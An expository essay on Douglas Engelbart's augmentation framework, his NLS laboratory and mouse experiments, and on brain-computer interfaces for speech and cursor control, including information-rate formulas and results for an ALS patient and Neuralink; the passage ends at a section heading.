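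The idea that intelligence comes from organization is a reason not to look for it in one component, but it explains little by itself. A car engine also does what none of its parts can do alone, yet people don't call it intelligent. To explain intelligence fully, we would need to know which kinds of organization produce it. The idea is more useful in practice, because the same person with the same tools may achieve more if someone improves how the person and the tools work together.

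During the study, people joked that Engelbart was looking for an "intelligence amplifier", Ashby's term. He rejected the term at first because he hoped only to match existing intelligence better to the problems, not to make anybody more intelligent. He changed his mind because of synergism, through which the H-LAM/T system as a whole can show more intelligence than the unaided person. He attributed the amplified intelligence to the system, not to any increase in the person's native intelligence. A good result from the system is therefore poor evidence of what the person could do, or could check, without the tools.

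### Four stages and the Neo-Whorfian hypothesis

Engelbart described four stages in the development of human intellectual ability:

1. Concept manipulation needs no words. Someone lets a door swing shut, suddenly pictures the person behind carrying hot coffee and sticky pastries, and reaches back to stop the door.
2. Symbol manipulation takes place in the head. A shepherd with 27 sheep can remember one number instead of the appearance of every sheep.
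3. Manual external symbol manipulation uses something outside the head, such as a stick and sand or a pencil and paper.
4. Automated external symbol manipulation uses a machine that arranges, stores, recalls and transforms the symbols on a display, quickly and with little input from the person.

Engelbart expected automation to bring concepts that nobody could yet imagine, just as people who had never drawn or written could not have predicted the bar graph or long division. He presented the stages as history in 1962, but in a revised version, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), he called the progression "not necessarily historical". This is easier to defend, since he gave no evidence about when people acquired each ability.

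The American linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf had argued that the structure of a culture's language limits its view of the world. On this view, if a language has no words for a kind of concept, its speakers struggle to express it and are less likely to learn much about it. Engelbart acknowledged the counter-argument that people who often need a concept will find a way to express it, but he leaned towards Whorf's view. He observed that English had changed much less since Shakespeare than daily life had, and he thought it unlikely to be the best possible language for solving problems.

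He then added what he called the Neo-Whorfian hypothesis, that the means people use to handle symbols outside their heads directly affect the development of both their language and their capability for intellectual work. If Whorf was right as well, a pen or a computer would influence thought both directly and through its effect on language.

### The pencil and the brick

Engelbart tested this by making a writing tool worse, which he found simpler than giving people a better way to handle symbols and seeing whether their thinking changed. He imagined brains like ours developing in a world where the neatest writing instrument was as unwieldy as a brick. He then fastened a pencil to a brick and compared writing with it to typing and ordinary pencil writing.

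The brick made writing slower and less precise. Hurrying required larger letters, and writing the passage twice tired an untrained hand and arm. Engelbart then asked what civilization would be like if people had never had a better instrument. He thought that commerce and government would have kept records very differently, that the effort of writing would have discouraged many people from attempting long calculations and arguments, and that scripts would have needed less movement. He concluded that the tool would very likely have affected thought and language too.

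The trial supports only the claim about handwriting. Engelbart compared the speed and neatness of a written passage and did not test the quality of anybody's ideas. A few minutes with an awkward tool also cannot show what people would do after generations with it. They might develop stronger hands, memorize more or press marks into clay with a fingernail. Engelbart's argument about civilization is plausible, but it would be about as plausible without the trial, and he claimed only a little intuitive support from it. In the corresponding passage of the 1963 version, he left out the brick trial and kept another example, a cheap pocket device that displays a dictionary definition in under three seconds.

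The brick worked better as an explanation. In *Computer Lib/Dream Machines*, Nelson (1974) called it a "beautiful example" from a man who could not yet demonstrate augmentation itself. Roach (2024) used it in *Writing Bricks* to introduce the effect of tools on writing and research.

### Later evidence on tools and thought

In *How the Writing Medium Shapes the Writing Process*, Haas (1989) found that writers planned less with a word processor than with pen and paper, especially before they began to write. This fits Engelbart's prediction about disorderly first drafts. Whether planning less is an improvement depends on whether the writer later reorganizes the draft.

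In *The Pen Is Mightier Than the Keyboard*, Mueller and Oppenheimer (2014) had students take notes on recorded talks by hand or on a laptop. The laptop users copied more of the speaker's exact words and did worse on questions about concepts. In *Don't Ditch the Laptop Just Yet*, Urry and colleagues (2021) repeated the first experiment from that paper with 142 participants. The laptop users again copied more, but the people who wrote by hand did not do reliably better on the quiz. The tool affected the notes people took, but it is doubtful that it affected how well they understood the talks.

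The abacus provides better evidence that a tool can change thinking. Practised users can calculate without one by moving imaginary beads. In *Representing Exact Number Visually Using Mental Abacus*, Frank and Barner (2012) studied children in India who had learned to do this. Doing a language task at the same time disrupted their calculations relatively little, whereas it disrupted untrained people's calculations more. The children apparently calculated with images instead of words, so they had kept a way of thinking that came from a physical tool.

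In *Learning Mathematics in a Visuospatial Format* (2016), Barner and colleagues followed 204 schoolchildren for three years in a randomized trial. The children who learned the mental abacus became better at arithmetic than the others, but the training did not improve basic abilities such as working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. This agrees with Engelbart's view that people can gain a powerful method without a rise in native intelligence. It also suggests a limit to his hypothesis, since years of practice with the tool changed one skill but not thinking in general. None of these experiments tests whether a culture's writing tools change its language.

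### The augmented architect

Engelbart had opened his report with a more hopeful picture, of an architect designing a building for a steep hillside. The architect already has several layouts in mind. He works at a screen about three feet on a side, controlled by a computer he calls his "clerk". When he points to two places on the site, the clerk displays the distance and the difference in height between them. When he specifies a six-inch floor slab and concrete walls twelve inches thick and eight feet high, the clerk redraws the scene. He moves the structure about five feet to suit the hillside. Then he checks whether sunlight reflected from the windows could blind drivers on the road above, and the clerk calculates that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

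The architect sets the goals and judges the results, while the clerk calculates, draws and remembers. The architect thinks of the glare from the window and decides whether half an hour of it matters. This division of work helps a lot with problems he thinks to look for, but less with a danger that doesn't occur to him. Other people may catch that danger, because the architect saves the finished design on tape with the reasoning behind it, and the client, a builder or another architect can explore it and add notes. They can find out why a wall is in a certain place and object to the reason.

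All of them see views that the computer has prepared, not the stored design itself. Engelbart wrote that what the computer actually stores "need be none of our concern", provided that it shows us symbols consistent with the way we think our information is organized. This condition matters because if a fault in the program removes a drain from every view, nothing on the screen will alert the architect.

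### When the artifact takes over the executive capability

Engelbart mostly left the executive capability with the human, who is at various times the system's policy maker, goal setter, supervisor, work scheduler, clerk and janitor. But he allowed exceptions. In a long fictional demonstration, a researcher called Joe shows a visitor an augmentation system several years in the future. Joe needs a name and a definition for a new concept, so he starts a program that displays a series of questions, each based on his previous answers. After a little over a minute, it produces two possible names, a memory aid, a list of similar concepts and a definition. Joe explains that the computer is "in the executive seat" during this process.

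Joe still chooses to run the program, and he can take the definition apart afterwards, but he does not need to remember the rules behind the questions. He says the program's definitions are hard to improve, which gives him little reason to examine them. Elsewhere he compares the system to a helper who carries out the routine steps of a complicated procedure and hands him the difficult ones, so that neither has to understand the whole procedure. Someone in that position could answer every question correctly without noticing that the whole job had gone wrong.

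An AI agent can take over much more. Suppose a manager asks one to write and send a memo explaining why next year's travel budget must fall by a tenth. The agent plans the memo, looks up the figures, writes the text, chooses the recipients and sends it. It has carried out every process in Engelbart's example and most of the executive work, while the manager has only chosen the goal. The manager can spend the hours saved on something else, as when hiring a contractor.

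A manager who delegates this work may understand the problem less well. Engelbart expected plans to change as a person's understanding grew, and wanted the person to stay alert to reasons for changing the goal. A manager who gathered the figures might have noticed that one cancelled project accounts for all the overspending, so no cut is necessary. The agent might notice this too, but if it only follows the instruction, the staff receive a well-written memo supporting a mistaken policy. Even if the cut is right, the manager has a solution without much understanding of the problem, and Engelbart's definition of augmentation includes both.

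Joe's system links the statements in a plan to the reasons for them. When he considers swapping two steps in the way he files stray thoughts, he finds after about three seconds of searching that the swap would cripple part of his planning review. As a precaution, an agent could keep a similar record for its supervisor to check, but the record would help only if it gave the reasons that actually determined what the agent did.

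Joe also spends about five minutes of every hour reviewing his progress. He considers this comparable to a daily review for his visitor, because he gets so much more done in an hour. An agent should likewise be reviewed according to how much work it has done rather than how much time has passed. If it does a day's work in five minutes, a supervisor who checks it hourly has twelve days' work to review each time.

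### Measurement, Whorf and the individual

Engelbart had no measure of how well a whole H-LAM/T system performs. His definition of augmentation combines faster understanding, better solutions and other improvements, but includes no way to weigh them against one another. If one system helps an architect produce a sound design in two days, and another helps produce a slightly better design in four, we cannot tell from the definition which system to prefer.

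Engelbart acknowledged that no existing theory could evaluate such a system and that progress would require experiments. He proposed starting with computer programmers, because their work can be judged by a simple test, "Does it actually work?" He thought that good new methods would produce gains obvious without sophisticated measurement, and that if none were obvious after a year or so, the researchers should become more scientific. This approach is reasonable for large gains, such as halving the time it takes to find a fault, but riskier for small ones, particularly when people are judging tools they built themselves. A program can also work perfectly and serve the wrong purpose. Engelbart's most impressive figure is not evidence of the system's value, because it comes from a fictional character, Joe, who says that three people with the system are perhaps ten times as effective as three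 without it.

The reliance on Whorf is a less serious weakness. Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008), in *Number as a Cognitive Technology*, studied the Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose language has no words for exact numbers. The Pirahã could match a set of objects exactly while they could see it, but became inaccurate when they had to remember how many there were. Their language evidently did not prevent them from recognizing exact equality, but it gave them no convenient way to keep track of a quantity.

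This evidence favours the modest view that words are tools for particular tasks, which is all that most of the framework requires. Engelbart assumed the Neo-Whorfian hypothesis only "for the sake of discussion", and his points about the memo and the writing machine would hold even if it were false. His hopes for a redesigned language depend on it more. Joe's colleagues have invented a language that is precise on a screen but awkward to speak, and the only evidence that it helps them think is Joe's claim that it does.

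Another objection is that the H in H-LAM/T is a single human, although a memo has readers and a building has a client and neighbours. Engelbart set aside the benefits of cooperation when he described the four stages, but returned to them in the demonstration, where Joe describes teams that work on a shared body of notes and arguments. Members can attach an objection to the exact statement they dispute, and a specialist can have the computer replace a colleague's technical terms with his own definitions. Joe expects groups to benefit even more than individuals. *Historic Firsts*, a page on the Doug Engelbart Institute's website, also presents Engelbart's main concern as a vision for humanity rather than technology.

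Engelbart considered groups but said little about who would control a system that several people share. Joe reports that most disputes settle themselves as the argument develops. That may be true of disputes over whether a beam will hold, but it is less likely when the client wants a cheap building and the neighbours want a low one. Joe also mentions a program that searches the record of a team's work for the steps that contributed most and least to the result. He says this objective scoring had a surprisingly positive effect on the team. An employer could use the same scores to decide whom to dismiss, and Engelbart did not say who would decide what counts as a contribution.

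## Engelbart's laboratory: using the tools to build better tools

Engelbart ended his 1962 report with a research plan. He wanted to take the quickest gains first and use the added effectiveness to pursue the next ones. He expected the first gains to come from giving a person the minute-by-minute services of a computer with a display, and new ways of working with it.

Engelbart wanted to start with computer programmers partly because their work is easy to test. A programmer can also solve a realistic problem alone, needs little reference material and already works with computers. Programs follow exact rules, so a computer can search and alter them more easily than it can English prose. Most importantly, building an augmentation system is largely programming, so the researchers would be making tools for themselves, a strategy that became known as bootstrapping.

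### How the loop works

Engelbart recommended "turning loose" one or more groups of four to six people, who would go through the following steps again and again:

1. They build a simple aid, such as a program for writing and rearranging text on a screen.
2. They use it for their own plans, notes and programs.
3. They find out from daily use where the aid fails and which part of their work is now the slowest.
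4. They build the next aid with the help of the first, and discard early ideas that have turned out to be wrong.

Engelbart had previously wanted to begin with controlled experiments on specially trained subjects. By 1962 he preferred to start with "a quick and rough scaffolding", because the researchers would learn by using it which parts deserved careful engineering. A few people would monitor the whole effort and assess its progress.

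Whether the gains compound depends on how fast the tools become harder to build. Suppose the first tool takes 100 days and each finished tool makes the team 10 per cent faster. If every tool requires the same amount of work, the second takes 91 days and the tenth takes 42. If each requires 10 per cent more work than the one before, they all take 100 days. If each requires 20 per cent more, each takes longer than the last despite the team's better tools. The first pattern cannot last, since it would let the team finish any number of tools within 1,100 days.

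The loop can also stall because a tool helps with too little of the work. If programmers spend a fifth of their time editing text, an editor that eliminated that time would make them only 25 per cent faster. Repairs and training also take time, and may use up all the time a new tool saves.

Engelbart's tools left the decisions to the researchers who used them, unlike the AI systems that now do part of AI research. If a command deleted the wrong word, the person who noticed could often fix the program. But people who build tools for themselves are less likely to notice if nobody else wants to use them.

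### The oN-Line System

Funding came slowly. In *Doug Engelbart Introduction by Charles Irby*, a history of the laboratory, Engelbart recalled that one agency had turned him down because Palo Alto was too far from the centres of computer expertise. Then Licklider, the author of *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, took charge of a new computing office at the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). He funded Engelbart in early 1963, but asked him to use a computer in Santa Monica, about 300 miles away. The first year produced little, and an unexpected offer from Bob Taylor, a psychologist at NASA, kept the programme going.

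The result was the oN-Line System, or NLS. *A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart and English, 1968) describes a version with twelve consoles connected to one computer, ten of them in the researchers' offices. Each console had a television screen, a keyboard, a mouse and a handset with five keys.

The early mouse was a wooden case, 2 by 3 by 4 inches, on two wheels set at right angles. One wheel registered sideways movement and the other movement towards or away from the user. The computer moved a mark on the screen to match.

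Users pressed the handset's five keys singly or together, like the notes of a chord. This gave 2⁵ − 1 = 31 combinations, and the letters were coded as the binary numbers from 1 to 26. One key produced *a*, another *b*, and both together *c*. People needed about five hours of practice before the handset was worth using. It was slower than typing with two hands, but it left the other hand free for the mouse. A user could enter "DW", for "delete word", with one hand while pointing at the word with the other.

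NLS divided documents into "statements", which could be headings, sentences or paragraphs. Each statement's number gave its place in an outline, so 3E4 was the fourth item under 3E. A writer could link one statement to another by number or by name. Names were safer, because inserting a new statement could change the numbers of the ones after it.

Readers could choose how many levels of the outline and how many lines of each statement to see. They could also filter statements by content, for example to show only those with "memory" within four words of "allocation". Skilled users changed these settings several times within a few seconds. This made a long file much easier to explore, although a reader who displayed only the first line of each statement could miss a warning in the second line.

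According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, Engelbart's team was using NLS for all its plans, programs and reports by 1968. The laboratory already had something like the copying typewriter he had imagined in 1962. *Study for the Development of Human Intellect Augmentation Techniques* (1967) states that nobody had retyped any of its text after first entering it.

Engelbart and English also reported that people disliked reading numbered statements at first but later preferred them. That could mean the format was better or that readers had become used to it.

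For meetings, the laboratory put six displays in the middle of a table that seated twenty people. All the displays showed the same view, which one participant controlled. The others had mice that only moved a large arrow, so they could point out a mistake but not correct it.

On 9 December 1968, Engelbart presented the system at a computer conference in San Francisco. According to SRI's *The computer mouse and interactive computing*, the 90-minute demonstration included live text editing, linked documents, several windows on one screen and a teleconference with a shared screen. Engelbart and a colleague in Menlo Park, about 30 miles away, worked on the same text while the colleague's face appeared on the display.

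Irby, who was in the audience, was "completely blown away". He found William English, the engineer in charge, offered to help, and then spent seven years at the laboratory. The demonstration was good evidence that the system worked and that practised people could use it fluently. But Engelbart did not compare the system with another way of doing the same work, so nobody could tell from the demonstration how much better the team's thinking had become.

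### Testing the mouse

The laboratory had made a comparison of this kind for one component. English, Engelbart and Berman (1967), in *Display-Selection Techniques for Text Manipulation*, tested the mouse against three other devices that people already used to select text on a screen:

- A light pen, which the user points directly at the screen.
- A joystick, which either set the mark's position or controlled its speed.
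- A Grafacon, a pivoting arm with a knob, originally made for tracing curves.

They also tried a lever under the desk that the user moved with a knee.

Eight people who knew the system and three who had never used it took part. A block of nine x's, or of nine groups of five x's, appeared somewhere on the screen. The participant pressed the space bar, moved the same hand to the device and selected the middle x or group. The experienced people practised for about two minutes on each device, then selected 32 targets of each type. They then repeated the tests with the devices in reverse order. Each person began with a different device, which helped to keep practice or tiredness from favouring one. The beginners had no practice and selected 80 single x's with each device.

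English and colleagues timed both the reach from the keyboard and the movement to the target. In a second set of results they added a penalty for errors, equal to the error rate times 30 per cent of the average time. If selections took 2 seconds on average and one in ten was wrong, the penalty was 0.06 seconds per selection. The 30 per cent was roughly the time needed to press a key that cancelled a wrong selection, and it allowed no time for noticing the mistake.

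The experienced group was fastest and most accurate with the mouse, but the beginners were faster with the knee lever and the light pen. Nobody had to reach for the lever, and pointing a pen at something comes naturally. The joystick came last in both groups. Engelbart later recalled, in a passage reproduced by Ohio State University, that the mouse "won in every category", but that doesn't match the beginners' times.

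The ranking warrants caution for several reasons. McCann (1978), in *Graphic Display Interaction*, pointed out that the paper included no statistical measures, so it is hard to judge which differences were larger than chance would produce. The mark on the screen moved four times as far as the joystick but only twice as far as the mouse, which made fine control harder with the joystick. The light pen had a clumsy holder. Some of the experienced participants had often used the devices in the laboratory that invented the mouse. English and colleagues acknowledged many of these defects and warned against applying the results to other joysticks or light pens.

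Card, English and Burr (1978), in *Evaluation of Mouse, Rate-Controlled Isometric Joystick, Step Keys, and Text Keys*, later found that the mouse was the fastest of the four devices and produced the fewest errors. With the mouse, the time needed to reach a target followed Fitts's law, increasing with the distance to the target and decreasing with its size. The rate of increase was close to that in other hand-eye coordination tasks, which suggests that the mouse itself added little difficulty. The experiment did not include the light pen, so it did not settle whether the light pen or the mouse was better for beginners.

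### Improving the way people improve

Engelbart later divided an organization's work into three activities. Activity A is its core task, B improves how people do A, and C improves how they do B. In a hospital, A is treating patients. B might be redesigning the form that nurses use to record medicines, and C might be finding a quicker way to test new forms. He had already planned something similar in 1962, with one group of researchers building systems for outside users and another building tools for both groups.

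C is easy to neglect because its benefits come late. Suppose that B raises a hospital's output by 5 per cent a year. Moving 3 per cent of the staff from A to C cuts output immediately but lets B raise it by 6 per cent a year. The hospital produces less than it otherwise would have for three years, but more from the fourth year, and nearly 7 per cent more after ten years. A manager with a two-year budget would see only the loss. The gain also depends on C working, which is hard to check in the meantime.

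Engelbart thought that organizations could share the cost of C, the work of getting better at improving, even if they competed at A, their main work. Two hospitals that compete for patients can still use the same method for testing their forms, but each may prefer to let the other pay for developing it.

### How the programme ended

In the history that Irby introduced, Engelbart wrote that the laboratory grew from about 18 people in 1969 to about 45 in 1976. NASA had stopped funding it by 1969, but ARPA and the Air Force continued until 1977. From 1974, more of the money was for applications and targets that other organizations had chosen, and Engelbart wrote that his own line of research "virtually stopped". In 1977, SRI transferred the system to Tymshare, a computer services company, which renamed it AUGMENT and sold it for office work.

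A change in what the money was for explains the decline better than a loss of funding, because the staff grew while the research was stalling. Researchers who work to a client's specification have less time to fix whatever slows them down, and those fixes had driven the loop. This account comes from Engelbart himself, but he did not use it to excuse his own part. He wrote that he could not blame the market for not being ready, and that in his blackest moods he could blame only the man in charge, himself.

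SRI was also a poor fit for Engelbart's laboratory. Most SRI laboratories were loose federations of small groups that found their own contracts, while his had to maintain one growing system for years and also ran it as a service for outside clients. He thought this was no stranger than physicists operating an accelerator, but SRI's budgets and management were not designed for it.

Several members of the team moved to Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), including English in 1971. According to *Designing Interactions*, they took NLS with them. NLS was one of several influences on the Alto, an early personal computer with a graphical display, though the book overstates its role by calling it the foundation. The move clearly helped the mouse to survive, but it must also have hurt the laboratory, since English had managed much of the engineering. The departures began before the change in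 funding, so they were not simply a result of it. They also do not fully explain the laboratory's end, since Engelbart continued to recruit.

### Long training or easy learning

Some PARC researchers also wanted a system that was easier to learn than Engelbart's. He was willing to ask users for weeks of training if it made them much more capable. He liked to compare easy systems to tricycles, which anyone can ride, but not very far. Xerox designed its Star office computer, released in 1981, for people who would not study a computer for its own sake. Users pointed at pictures of documents and folders instead of memorizing commands. Irby, who had been so impressed by Engelbart's 1968 demonstration, was one of the Star's designers.

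The pointing experiment illustrates the dispute, because the best device for the experienced group was not the best for beginners. English and colleagues concluded that researchers cannot judge such devices by their "appeal to inexperienced users". This is right for someone who will use a system all day. If the handset saves two seconds on each of 300 commands a day, it saves ten minutes a day, which makes up for five hours of practice in 30 working days. A person who uses the system once a week would need 30 weeks, and may have forgotten the chords by then.

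People also have to choose a system before they experience its benefits. Engelbart could offer prospective users his team's word and an impressive demonstration, but no measurement of what trained people gained in their own work. Without that evidence, they had good reason to hesitate before spending weeks learning NLS. The difficulty of learning it probably limited sales more than it damaged the research, since the researchers had already learned it.

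### What others adopted

Barnes (1997), in *Douglas Carl Engelbart*, argued that the computer industry had spent twenty years implementing Engelbart's ideas without realizing it. The mouse, on-screen editing, linked documents, windows and video meetings are now ordinary. Not all of these began with Engelbart. Barnes also describes the memex, a desk in which a reader could permanently join two documents. The American engineer Vannevar Bush imagined it in a 1945 article that Engelbart read while in the navy. Myers (1998) credits other groups of the 1960s with parts of the modern interface, including direct handling of graphics at Imperial College and icon selection at Lincoln Laboratory.

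The handset never caught on, and few people now write in numbered statements. Shared documents are common, but organizations seldom redesign their language, methods and training along with their software, as the H-LAM/T framework required. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'* argues that research and the market took a different path and fell far short of what Engelbart had shown to be possible. The Institute exists to promote his work, but its complaint is partly fair, because companies copied his devices much more readily than his way of working.

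Programmers are the main exception, as Engelbart might have expected. In 2005, Linus Torvalds wrote Git, a program that records every change to code, because he needed it for his work on the Linux operating system. Within days he was using Git to manage its own development. Git is hard to learn, but millions of programmers have learned it, and those with the skill can change it themselves. Most people who use an office program can only report a fault and wait for the manufacturer to fix it.

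## Reading intentions from the brain, and how fast it can be done

Engelbart's mouse and handset both need a working hand. A brain-computer interface takes commands directly from the brain, so it is most useful to people who cannot move or speak. One of them, a man researchers call T15, has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. When he joined a trial in 2023, aged 45, he could move his eyes and, to a limited extent, his neck, but only expert interpreters could understand his speech. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface for speech and cursor control* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how his system turns brain activity into words on a screen.

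### From nerve cell to word

T15 tries to say a sentence, and the system processes the signals in six steps:

1. Four implanted arrays, with 64 electrodes each, record from his speech motor cortex, the part of the brain that drives the lips, tongue and voice. Each electrode measures the voltage around it 30,000 times a second.
2. A nerve cell that fires produces a brief jump in voltage, called a spike. A computer removes slow changes and shared noise, then counts a spike whenever the voltage crosses a threshold of 4.5 times its typical size.
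3. The computer also measures the power of the signal at each electrode. The spike count and the power are the "features", which makes 512 numbers for 256 electrodes, updated every 20 milliseconds.
4. Every 80 milliseconds, the decoder converts recent features into probabilities for the 39 speech sounds of American English and for silence. It is a neural network trained on T15's earlier sentences.
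5. Language models combine these probabilities with the likelihood of different word sequences, choosing from more than 125,000 words.
6. The words appear on the screen while he is still speaking. When he finishes, the system recalculates the whole sentence and can read it aloud in a synthetic copy of his former voice.

The fifth step can correct a mistake in the fourth. Suppose T15 says "feed the cat", and the decoder gives the last sound a probability of 0.5 for *p* and 0.4 for *t*. On the sounds alone, the result would be "cap". If "cat" is 20 times as likely as "cap" after "feed the", the combined score for "cat" is 16 times that for "cap". The same process can produce a fluent sentence that T15 did not intend. He rated "we were to understand or figure out in that moment" as incorrect, although a listener would not notice anything wrong with the English.

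T15 moves a cursor by imagining movements of his right hand. A second decoder estimates the intended direction and speed, and a third detects clicks. Because he sees the cursor move, he can correct its path continuously. When he uses the system to speak, he mostly notices errors after the word has appeared. He can then correct them with his eyes or the cursor, and he rates each sentence for accuracy. Sentences he confirms as correct become training data, so a mistake he overlooks can affect the speech decoder.

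### Where to put the sensors

Sensors closer to the nerve cells record more detail, but getting them there carries more risk.

| Position | What the sensors record | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| In brain tissue | Spikes from single cells and small groups | Opening the skull, bleeding, infection, tissue damage, loss of signal |
| On the brain's surface | Combined activity of many cells under each electrode | Opening the skull, bleeding, infection |
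| In a blood vessel | Combined activity near a large vein | Blood clots, damage to the vessel |
| Outside the skull | Activity of large areas, blurred by skull and scalp | Skin irritation, very little else |

T15's electrodes are in his brain tissue, and after more than 19 months, over 90 per cent of those on each array could still detect spikes. But wires pass through his skin to sockets on his skull, and carers need about 20 minutes a day to connect him. Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, makes a wireless implant called the N1. According to Business Today, it has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads. In *The Merge*, Vance describes how a surgeon removes a circular piece of skull so that a robot can sew the threads into the motor cortex.

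Doctors can avoid opening the skull by passing electrodes to the brain through a vein in the neck. Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested such an implant in four people with severe paralysis. Over a year, they found no serious adverse events related to the device, blocked vessels or movement of the device. Four people are too few to rule out an uncommon complication. The device had only 16 electrodes, all within one large vein, so it supports simple choices such as clicks much better than fluent speech.

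Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp. It allows some people to choose letters by attending to flashing symbols, but the review *Advances in neuroprostheses* describes such systems as limited in speed and practicality. In *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, Lévy and colleagues (2025) asked 35 healthy volunteers to type sentences while sensors outside the head recorded their brain activity. The decoder got 67 per cent of characters wrong with EEG and 32 per cent wrong with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields. Neither method requires surgery, but the magnetoencephalography scanner is too large to carry around the house.

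### Counting bits per second

Speed alone is a poor measure, since a system could make 100 selections a minute and get most of them wrong. The information rate accounts for errors and for the number of choices. A widely used formula, named after Jonathan Wolpaw, gives the bits conveyed by one selection:

*B* = log₂ *N* + *P* log₂ *P* + (1 − *P*) log₂((1 − *P*)/(*N* − 1))

Here *N* is the number of choices and *P* is the probability that the system selects the right one. The first term is what a perfect selection would convey, and the other two subtract the uncertainty that errors leave behind. With four choices and 90 per cent accuracy,

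*B* = 2 − 0.137 − 0.491 ≈ 1.37 bits.

At 20 selections a minute, this makes 27.4 bits a minute, or about 0.46 bits per second. At 25 per cent accuracy, which random guessing would achieve, the rate would be zero.

The formula assumes that all choices are equally likely and equally easy to recognize, and that each wrong choice is as likely as any other. It also leaves out the effort of correcting errors. *Exploring Combinations of Different Color and Facial Expression Stimuli for Gaze-Independent BCIs* therefore gives a "practical" rate as well. Every wrong letter requires two more selections, a backspace and the right letter, so an error rate of 10 per cent reduces the rate by 20 per cent. The 0.46 bits per second in the example would fall to 0.37, before allowing for pauses between selections.

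Researchers who study cursors often use a grid task instead. In *Single-trial dynamics of motor cortex and their applications to brain-machine interfaces*, monkeys faced a grid of 36 squares that resembled a keyboard. One square was the target, but holding the cursor over any square for 450 milliseconds selected it. Pandarinath, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2017), in *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface*, calculated the bit rate in grid tasks as

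*B* = log₂(*N* − 1) × max(*S*c − *S*i, 0)/*t*,

where *S*c and *S*i are the numbers of correct and incorrect selections and *t* is the time in seconds. The formula uses *N* − 1 because a real keyboard needs one key for deleting. Each incorrect selection cancels a correct one, because the user would have to spend a selection deleting it.

The two formulas can give very different results for the same performance. Suppose someone makes 20 selections a minute on a grid of 36 squares. At 90 per cent accuracy, Wolpaw's formula gives 1.40 bits per second and the grid formula gives 1.37. At 50 per cent accuracy, Wolpaw's formula gives 0.54, while the grid formula gives zero because the user would spend all their time deleting mistakes. Figures from the two formulas therefore cannot be compared unless one is recalculated from the original selections.

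Even two results from the grid formula may not be comparable if the grids differ in size. With his neural cursor, T15 reached 2.90 bits per second on a grid of 196 small squares but only 1.67 on a grid of 36 larger ones, where each selection conveys less information. With an eye tracker, which needs no surgery, he reached 0.80 bits per second on the small squares and 2.59 on the larger squares, where it was faster than his implant.

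### Speech and cursor results

In 2019, a volunteer in a Stanford laboratory used an implant to type 18 words a minute, a record at the time. MIT Technology Review's *An ALS patient set a record for communicating via a brain implant* (2023) reported that another volunteer, T12, had reached 62 words a minute by trying to speak. She was faster largely because she did not have to pick out letters one by one. The review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* gives error rates for T12 and for a participant with electrodes on the surface of the brain, who reached 78 words a minute. Decoding has since become much more accurate.

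| Participant and task | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface electrodes, attempted speech (2023) | 1,024 | 78 | 25% |
| T12, attempted speech (2023) | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% |
| T15, copying sentences while making sounds (2026) | 125,000 | 30.6 | Under 1% |
| T15, copying sentences silently (2026) | 125,000 | 49.7 | 3.5% |
| Neuralink participant, company report (2026) | 125,000 | 75 | 5.8% |

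The strongest peer-reviewed result of 2025 and 2026 is T15's use of the system at home, with no researchers present. Over nearly two years he used it for more than 3,800 hours and communicated 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute. He also kept a full-time job. He had previously managed 6.3 words a minute with a head-operated mouse and 6.8 through interpreters, so the implant made him about eight times as fast.

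He did not rate a sentence as correct if it said "cat" instead of "cats". By this strict standard, 53.3 per cent of his sentences were right immediately. He corrected another 12.9 per cent and rated 26.1 per cent as mostly correct, which leaves about 8 per cent that were wrong. His sentences averaged 11 words. If errors occurred independently, a word error rate of 6 per cent would leave about half of such sentences fully correct, so decoding was less accurate at home than in the copying tests. Card and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and point out that they studied only one man, so others may not do as well.

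Turning brain activity directly into sound requires no set vocabulary and no wait for a finished sentence. Wairagkar and colleagues (2025) did this with T15 in *An Instantaneous Voice-Synthesis Neuroprosthesis*, and he could also change his intonation and sing simple melodies. Listeners understood nearly 60 per cent of the words, compared with about 4 per cent of his natural speech. The text system is still much easier to understand.

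Some users would rather not try to move their mouths, because it is tiring. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* tested decoding on sentences that three people only imagined saying. With a vocabulary of 50 words, 14 to 33 per cent of the words were wrong. Two of the three people, including T15, also tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with error rates of 26 to 54 per cent. A system that decodes imagined speech might also read things against the user's wishes.

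Neuralink announced its figure of 75 words a minute on X on 28 October 2026. *«Телепатия»* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, says that one participant with ALS reached that speed in the first week of training. The company called the speed comparable to ordinary conversation, though people without speech problems typically talk at about 160 words a minute. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) points out that the prototype has no scientific or regulatory certification.

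The claim is plausible, since the speed is close to the 2023 records and T15 has already exceeded the accuracy. But it is a company's report on one person. To compare it with T15's results, we would need to know whether the participant copied or composed the sentences, how many sentences there were, and whether the speed lasted.

Neuralink has also reported the highest cursor rate. In 2024, it said that its first participant, Noland Arbaugh, had reached 8.0 bits per second on a grid task, compared with 2.90 for T15. T15's result is also impressive because his electrodes are in the speech area, while Arbaugh's are in the area that controls the hand.

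For sensors outside the skull, *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured 0.32 to 0.47 bits per second with a headband and 4.78 to 6.37 with an ordinary mouse. The headband also picks up signals from muscles and eye movements, so even this low rate does not come from the brain alone. These figures measure how quickly people point at targets of different sizes and distances, so they are not directly comparable with either grid result.

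### The estimate of ten bits per second

Musk promised in October 2026 that the output of Neuralink's implant would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years". He has also given bandwidth as a reason to merge with AI. Whether an implant can be that fast depends partly on how quickly people can decide what to say.

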